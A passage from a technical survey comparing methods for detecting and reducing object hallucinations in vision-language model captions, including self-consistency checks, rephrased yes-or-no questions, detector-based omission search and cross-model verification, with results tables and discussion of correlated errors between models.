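The simplest way to check a caption is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about the image. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, noticed that LLaVA-v1.5 would describe a potted plant in a long caption, then answer no when asked whether the same image contained one. In samples they checked by hand, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's "no" answers were correct 94% of the time for questions about whether an object existed, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations.

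They used these contradictions as training data instead of filtering captions one by one. The model writes three captions of an image, and a program turns each object mentioned into a question such as "Is there a knife in the image?" The same model answers these questions with the image in view. In each pair of captions, the one with fewer "no" answers becomes the preferred example and the other becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the model more likely to write captions like the preferred ones and less likely to write ones like the rejected ones.

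The trained model writes one caption per image without follow-up questions, so the check adds no delay when the model is used. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-v1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while coverage of the labelled objects fell from 51.4% to 50.2%. The paper's ablations give a lower starting rate of 29.4%, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller. LLaVA-NeXT's share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.5% to 32.4%, but it lost more coverage than LLaVA-v1.5, dropping from 63.1% to 59.7%.

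Counting "no" answers favours captions that say little. A caption with four objects and no contradictions beats one with ten objects and a single contradiction, even if the second describes the scene much better. Han and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter rule, under which the preferred caption had to make at least as many claims as the rejected one:

| Training of LLaVA-v1.5 | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
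|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Prefer fewer "no" answers | 10.3% | 50.2% |
| Same, with at least as many claims | 25.9% | 57.8% |

They kept the simpler rule because the stricter one allowed many more hallucinations. The stricter rule looks better for a system that must not overlook anything. The model trained with it beat the untrained model on both measures and raised coverage by almost seven points, even though the rule discarded 53% of the training pairs. That model still left more than 40% of the labelled objects unmentioned.

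### Rephrasing each question

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on the wording. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents TACO, a method that checks each fact in a caption with several versions of the same question. A text model from Anthropic's Claude family splits the caption into single facts and writes the questions and their rephrasings. The captioner answers every version with the image as input. Claude then rewrites the caption to fit the answers, without access to the image.

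In the version of TACO that needs only text output, the confidence in a fact is the share of the $n$ answers that match the majority answer $\bar{a}$:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \bar{a}].$$

Four "yes" answers and one "no" give a confidence of 0.8. This self-consistency check compares answers to one question about the image instead of whole captions, much as Farquhar and colleagues did for single claims in biographies. Rephrasing the question varies the answers more than random sampling, which hardly changes a yes-or-no answer. The answers disagreed more when the majority was wrong than when it was right, as the check requires.

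TACO reduced inventions in AMBER captions from all three models tested, with a small loss of coverage each time:

| Captioner | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5% → 29.1% | 51.1% → 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9% → 36.6% | 61.9% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8% → 28.4% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

TACO draws all its questions from the caption, so it never checks for objects that the caption omitted. It can also delete real objects from the caption if the captioner answers no too often. On HallusionBench, a set of difficult questions about images, CogVLM2 answered yes 17 percentage points too often without TACO and 7 points too rarely with it. LLaVA's 12-point excess of yes answers disappeared with TACO.

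The benefit of rephrasing depends on the questions. In an ablation with a version of TACO that also uses the model's probabilities, LLaVA decided whether particular objects were in a photograph. On the hardest set, it was 79.6% accurate when asked directly, 81.7% with TACO but no rephrasing, and 84.9% with the full method. On the easiest set, rephrasing added only 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues also found that LLaVA and CogVLM2 often misunderstood negative questions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?", so every question has to be positive.

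The number of model calls grows quickly as captions become more detailed. With five versions of each question, a caption containing 20 facts would need 100 calls to the captioner and 22 to Claude.

### Adding what the caption missed

Removing hallucinated objects from a traffic caption may not make it any safer if the caption still omits an obstacle. In *Hallucination Elimination and Semantic Enhancement Framework for Vision-Language Models in Traffic Scenarios*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a caption that includes a nonexistent traffic light and a nonexistent person beside a motorcycle but omits a traffic cone in the left lane. Their system, HCOENet, removes hallucinated objects and then searches the image for omitted ones.

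The removal stage extracts the object words from each sentence and uses two other VLMs to check whether the image contains each object. If their answers differ, a third VLM breaks the tie. A text model then rewrites the sentences without the rejected objects. In the search stage, an image-tagging model proposes objects from the image, a detector tries to locate each one, and a VLM writes a sentence about each detected object missing from the corrected caption.

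To test the result, Fan and colleagues gave descriptions of unusual road scenes to LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked which objects were present. Half of the questions were about objects that the scene did not contain. The published recall gives the first column below, and recall and precision together determine the second:

| Description | "No" for objects that are present | "Yes" for objects that are absent |
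|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.9% | 56.6% |
| Removal only | 19.5% | 44.6% |
| Search only | 9.9% | 60.9% |
| Removal and search | 11.7% | 52.3% |

Removal alone, like exclusion in the Gothenburg study, reduced false content but increased omissions. Adding the search left fewer missed objects than in the original description. It also brought back much of the false content, but the final description still contained less of it than the original.

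The detector is essential to this balance. When Fan and colleagues used the tagging model's proposals without trying to locate them with the detector, the system wrongly answered only 5.9% of questions about present objects but 85% of those about absent ones. It missed few objects, but it reported so many absent ones that its warnings carried almost no information.

HCOENet only adds types of object that the caption is missing, so if the corrected caption already mentions a person, the search stage will not describe a second person who is stepping into the road. The team also used HCOENet to prepare training data, which suits it better than making decisions in a moving car because the whole process takes about 22 seconds per image.

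### Does a second look beat agreement?

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same LLaVA-NeXT captions, with objects that people had labelled as real or invented. Counting how many of 40 captions mentioned an object gave an AUROC of 73.5%. Asking LLaVA-NeXT "Is there a … in the photo?" about each object, and using the probability of "Yes", gave 81.4%. The second method also takes much less compute, because it needs one short question per object instead of 40 long captions.

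It would still remove many real objects, which is a problem for a system that needs complete descriptions. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the invented objects, the yes-or-no question would also flag about 72% of the real ones, and counting would flag 76%.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) provide less direct evidence in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*. They applied four variants of SelfCheckGPT to image descriptions from two datasets and compared them with token probabilities and with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. Agreement beat token probabilities in most cases, and the NLI variant usually measured it best. But NLI trailed the probe by 6 to 20 AUC-PR points, depending on the model and dataset.

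The probe reads internal states that the model computes with the image as input, which suggests that a VLM holds information about its errors that its repeated captions don't reveal. The comparison is uneven, however, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the agreement methods did not. The probe was also poor at detecting small changes. Changing "a red apple" to "a red orange" in an otherwise correct sentence hardly altered the internal state it used. Li and colleagues did not test simply asking the model again.

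HalDec-Bench shows how far a second look can go on a larger scale. Saito and colleagues showed each checker an image with one sentence from a caption and asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how well they matched. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Checker | Average over eight captioners | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |
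| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4% | 55.7% | 61.3% | 56.5% |

The best checkers were useful but far from reliable, and several smaller models were barely better than chance. Checkers were especially weak at detecting wrong numbers and errors in which way an object faces. The benchmark includes no agreement-based method for comparison. Its scores also cannot be compared with the 81.4% for LLaVA-NeXT, because whole sentences contain subtler errors than mistakes about whether an object is present.

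Errors by better captioners were harder to detect. No checker in the full comparison exceeded 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Models also tended to accept their own mistakes. GPT-4o, the model the Gothenburg group had check its own captions, scored its own false sentences higher than Llama 4's.

Checkers gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they saw each sentence on its own. Saito and colleagues suspect this is because opening sentences resemble the general descriptions common in training data. Counting agreement across captions, by contrast, failed on objects near the end. Combining the two methods might therefore catch errors that either one misses, though none of these studies tested this.

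Repairing a sentence requires both detecting that it contains an error and finding the wrong words. When the checkers only had to mark the error in a sentence known to contain one, the best of those tested, Llama 4, located 24% of the false passages on average.

Strict selection can compensate for a mediocre checker if losing true sentences doesn't matter. A smaller version of Llama 4 had an AUROC of only 67.8% on GPT-4o's captions, but just 5% of the fifth of sentences it scored highest were false. Keeping only that fifth is useful for assembling training data from millions of captions, but it would discard four out of five sentences from a description of a street.

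## Errors that every sample repeats, and checks by other models

Sampling measures how much a model's output varies, so it cannot expose a false statement that the model repeats in nearly every sample. Zhang, Li and colleagues raised this objection in *SAC3* (2023), the same year SelfCheckGPT appeared. They found two kinds of hallucination that self-consistency misses, one tied to the wording of the question and one to the model itself. To catch them, they added rephrasings of the question and a second model's answers to the check.

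### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are in text-only models. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0 and 15 times at temperature 0.5. The researchers called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistency checks can therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

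They then compared detectors on equally large sets of both kinds of error. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model's states | 89–98% | 81–93% |

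Semantic entropy fails almost by definition here, because the right-hand column contains only errors on which the samples agree. The second and third detectors also got worse, which is more surprising because neither compares samples. Repeated errors seem to resemble correct answers inside the model too. Running the first model's answer through the second model helped, and a probe on the second model alone sometimes did better than a probe on the first. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 87%, compared with 83% for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B.

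On harder questions, agreement between samples can be almost useless as a sign that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers hardly helped. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which varied more, the same restriction cut the error rate from 48% to 36%.

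Some of this steadiness came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before in only 56% of them. Changing the input can reveal instability that repeated sampling misses.

### Systematic inventions in photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a huge collection of web images for repeated errors by VLMs. They did the following for each of 380 types of object:

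1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might lead a VLM to report the object when it is absent. In a second variant, an image generator turns these descriptions into pictures and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{Yes}) - \log\,(1 - p_{\text{det}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{Yes})$ is the probability that the VLM answers yes when asked whether it can see the object, and $p_{\text{det}}$ is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is there.

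2. The program retrieves 20 real images similar to each description or generated picture. It keeps those for which the VLM answers yes and the detector finds nothing.
3. It retrieves 50 more images similar to each one it kept, repeats the test and groups the successes into clusters.

For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, this produced about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. For example, PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist. The labels are fairly reliable. In a sample of 3,800 images, people found the supposedly absent object in 5.2% and could not decide in 7.8%.

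The errors also persisted when the question was reworded. Across 11 phrasings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models answered yes 82% and 79% of the time, and PaliGemma 72%. The exception was a phrasing close to one from PaliGemma's training, which reduced its yes answers to 31%. A vote over rephrased questions, as in TACO, would confirm most of these hallucinations.

Augustin and colleagues selected these images because models fail on them, so the counts do not measure how often models fail on ordinary photographs. A model that answers yes to a question about a leopard might never mention one in a description.

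General knowledge can produce repeated errors as well. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, to count the legs or stripes. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the wrong ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge.

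Models that are wrong this often must share many of their errors. If two models each give the predicted wrong answer to 76% of the questions, they must both give it to at least 52% of them. The pictures are deliberately strange, but a driving system especially needs to notice strange things.

### Consulting a second model in uncertain cases

A better way of comparing the samples would probably not solve the problem. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how much any such comparison could achieve on text questions. They sampled ten answers per question and had a classifier measure how strongly each answer entailed each of the others. Semantic entropy and related methods reduce the resulting 10 × 10 table to one number in different ways. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from the same tables. Across three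 models and two datasets, the best existing method always performed nearly as well as the trained network.

They then added ten answers from a second model, the verifier. If $E(a,b)$ is the strength of entailment between 0 and 1, the two measures of disagreement for $m$ answers per model are

$$D_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} E(a_j, a_k), \qquad D_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} E(a_j, b_k),$$

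where the $a_j$ are the first model's answers and the $b_k$ the verifier's. Using both tables raised the estimated ceiling, sometimes even when the verifier was the weaker model.

To save computation, their method calls the verifier only when $D_{\text{self}}$ falls between two thresholds, and then decides by $D_{\text{cross}}$. It accepts the answer if $D_{\text{self}}$ is below the lower threshold and rejects it if $D_{\text{self}}$ is above the upper one. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC was 7 to 10 points, depending on the dataset. The method could keep 95% of that gain with 13.5% to 28% fewer verifier calls.

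That is a modest saving, since the verifier still has to answer 72% to 86.5% of the questions. Even achieving 70% of the gain requires using it for 40% to 49% of them. This suggests that a second model is useful well beyond the cases in which the first model's answers clearly vary. The method also misses errors that all ten answers repeat, because $D_{\text{self}}$ is then close to 0 and the answer is accepted without consulting the verifier. To catch such errors, a system would also have to send some of its most consistent answers to the second model.

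### Scoring captions against other models

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) uses other models for every input. It ranks models by how much they hallucinate, but it does so by scoring individual sentences, so the scores could also be used to filter out likely hallucinations.

In the explicit version, each evidence model $M_j$ describes the same input $N_j$ times. A language model judges whether each description supports sentence $r_i$ and assigns $x_i^{(n)}(M_j) = 0$ if it does and 1 if not. The score is a weighted average:

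$$C_{\text{explicit}}(r_i) = \frac{\sum_j \eta_j \sum_{n=1}^{N_j} x_i^{(n)}(M_j)}{\sum_j \eta_j N_j}.$$

In the implicit version, the evidence models write no descriptions of their own. Each receives the original input and the sentence and looks for factual errors, which gives a verdict $y_i(M_j)$ of 0 or 1:

$$C_{\text{implicit}}(r_i) = \sum_j \eta_j\, y_i(M_j).$$

The weights $\eta_j$ can favour models that contradict themselves less. If $S_j$ is the average SelfCheckGPT score of model $M_j$ and $T$ is a constant, then

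$$\eta_j = \frac{e^{-S_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{-S_k/T}}.$$

With $T = 0.1$, a model with a score of 0.1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 0.2. This rule treats consistency as a sign of reliability, so a model that repeats the same hallucinations would gain weight relative to the others.

The image test used nine VLMs, each serving as both captioner and evidence model. People checked 3,237 facts in 270 descriptions, 30 per model. The table shows how well each method matched their judgements, first in ranking the nine models and then in scoring single descriptions:

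| Method | Ranking of models | Single descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | −10% | 21% |
| UniHD, which uses external tools | 33% | 37% |
| Explicit, unweighted | 75% | 35% |
| Implicit, weighted | 98% | 53% |

The values are correlations times 100. With nine models, a rank correlation of 98.33% means that the method swapped two adjacent models and ranked the rest correctly. The result for single descriptions matters more for filtering, and the best correlation there was only moderate. The lead also shrank when the reference was a ranking from two established benchmarks, with 50% for the implicit version and 44% for SelfCheckGPT.

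The implicit version did best on images. It shows other models the image and asks them about a sentence, whereas the explicit version compares the sentence with their captions. The explicit version is closer to a consistency check, and it did better than the implicit version on biographies and videos. *CrossCheckGPT* attributes that lead to more varied outputs.

### Separating what captions share from what they don't

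In the low-rank method that Long and colleagues tested on driving scenes, the vectors of the $n$ captions, with 1,024 entries each, become the rows of a matrix $M$. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad R = \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad E = M - R.$$

The program keeps the smallest number of patterns, $r$, for which the first $r$ values of $\sigma_i^2$ make up at least 95% of the total of all the values. $R$ is then the shared component and $E$ is the remainder. The hallucination score of caption $i$ is the length of its row in $E$, $h_i = \lVert E_i \rVert$, and the program selects the caption with the lowest score.

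Long and colleagues call the remainder sparse, which would mean it is concentrated in a few entries, but their method does not enforce this. They rejected a variant that does, because even a harmless paraphrase changes many entries of a caption's vector.

The 95% rule can give the best score to a caption that disagrees with all the others. Suppose nine captions have almost the same vector and a tenth is unrelated, with all vectors equally long. The first pattern accounts for only about 90% of the total, so the rule adds a second pattern, which fits the tenth caption perfectly and leaves it with no remainder. Real captions of one street differ much less, and in the tests the scores tended to rise with the share of false sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.52 to 0.67 with ten captions from one model and 0.71 with ten from three models.

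For the test, small versions of DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL wrote the captions at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o labelled each sentence with the help of the dataset's annotations, and people inspected the labels. The table shows how often the final caption contained no hallucination:

| | DeepSeek | LLaVA | Qwen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caption, no selection | 71% | 80% | 71% | – |
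| Best of ten by the low-rank score | 78% | 81% | 73% | 87% |
| Debate, led by this model | 82% | 79% | 81% | – |

The abstract reports a "19% improvement" over unfiltered captions, but the gain in the table is 7 to 16 points. The 19% may be a relative figure, since 87 is 19% more than 73.

Ten captions from three models gave a better result than ten from any one of them, so mixing models helped. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot correct an object that all the models hallucinate. Its value therefore depends on how often all the models hallucinate the same object.

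### How independent are different models?

The best evidence for VLMs comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 VLMs from eight families on about 37,600 questions about images. Models in a family share their architecture, training data and training methods. On the largest of the three datasets, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Independent models would have a correlation of 0.

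To express this as a number of independent voters, Bugaud uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table of correlations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The measure would be 17 if all 17 models were independent and 1 if they were identical. It was 2.9 on that dataset and between 2.5 and 3.6 across all three. So a fourth or tenth VLM may add far less to a panel than an independent vote would.

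Part of this correlation arises only because some questions are hard for every model. When two models are both wrong, a consistency check between them misses the error only if they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice text questions with three wrong options, where random errors would match a third of the time. The models agreed much more often than that, especially when both were accurate overall or came from the same developer. The vision model Llama 3.2 90B and the text model it builds on, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

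Estimates of how often models from different developers share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions both missed, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. These figures aren't directly comparable because the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model answered correctly. Shared mistakes are also more likely with four fixed options than with free answers, and Ding's comparison rests on only 12 to 15 jointly missed questions per pair. Captions are closer to free answers, but an expected object, such as a sink in a bathroom, may make shared mistakes more likely, much as fixed options do.

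In *DASH*, the share of misleading images that also fooled another VLM ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model with the CLIP vision encoder. A strong checker from another family would therefore have rejected most, but not all, of the objects that PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT invented. Augustin and colleagues built a test set from the images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and GPT-4o-mini reported the absent object in 23% of them.

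The same data give little evidence that models share errors because they share a vision encoder. PaliGemma uses the SigLIP encoder. Of two otherwise identical VLMs, the one with SigLIP accepted 34% to 44% of PaliGemma's false objects, while the one with CLIP accepted 49% to 60%. The CLIP version also answered yes more often when the object was present, so a general tendency to say yes may matter more than a shared encoder.

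Other measurements suggest that errors arise after the image is encoded. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that a question was about and recorded how much each model's answer probabilities changed. Six VLMs tended to ignore the blur on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 within model families and 0.37 across them. On 83 images where one model's answers hardly changed, a simple classifier could detect the blur from each model's encoder output 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that 84% of errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70% by Qwen2.5-VL-7B occur even though the model has encoded the necessary visual evidence. If so, a checker with a different encoder may still share the captioner's errors.

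### What a different family buys

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of shared acceptance is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Among 15 text models, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal states. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the internal states.

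The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than family. Take two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims:

| Second checker | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Other family, 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Same family, 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Replacing the second checker with a more accurate one from the same family reduces shared errors more than changing families does.

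Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Questions about whether a bus is left or right of a van would allow the same test on images. But the test gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

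### True details that only one model reports

A cross-model check removes errors specific to one model by treating details that other models do not mention as doubtful, but it can also remove true details. Suppose ten comparison captions come from three models, four from the strongest and three from each of the others. If only the strongest model mentions a distant cyclist, the cyclist's support score is at most 4 out of 10, and a check with a 50% threshold deletes the sentence about the cyclist. If the strongest model had generated all ten captions and mentioned the cyclist each time, the score would have been 10 out of 10.

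| Statement that recurs in every caption | Self-check | Cross-model check |
|---|---|---|
| False, from one model | Kept | Deleted |
| False, from all models | Kept | Kept |
| True, from one model | Kept | Deleted |
| True, from all models | Kept | Kept |

A cross-model check treats the first and third rows the same way, so it catches more errors but also loses true details that only one model detected.

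An example published by Long and colleagues illustrates how the score favours vague captions. Of ten captions of one street, the winner, with the lowest score, mentions parked cars, a person near the curb and light traffic, but no colours. The only caption to mention a traffic light has a score three times as high. It also names the colours of several cars, so the traffic light may not be the main reason. But the score would penalise a real traffic light mentioned in only one caption just as it would an invented one.

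Bugaud measured the corresponding loss for short answers. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the dataset, the best single model was right but the majority outvoted it. On the largest dataset, a vote weighted by accuracy beat the best model by only 0.4 points, whereas choosing the right model for each question would have beaten it by 8.8.

Giving each family one vote raised accuracy by 26 points on the outvoted questions, which made up 2.5% of that dataset. It also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the easy questions, which made up 48%, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Tuned versions did better. Weighting accurate families more heavily raised accuracy by 0.5 points, and training a classifier to choose among the candidate answers raised it by 0.7.

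The effect of choosing dissimilar models also depends on how much agreement is required. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing dissimilar text models removed about one wrong answer in ten under majority voting, but reduced the share of questions answered under rules that required near-unanimity.

The loss is probably larger for descriptions than for these questions, because every model on a panel has to answer a question, but a caption can leave the cyclist out. Asking the other models directly whether the image shows a cyclist, as the implicit version of *CrossCheckGPT* does with whole sentences, avoids this problem, but the checkers must still be able to detect the cyclist. LLaVA missed most of the pedestrians in the Gothenburg tests, so as a checker it might reject many road users that a better captioner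 had correctly reported.
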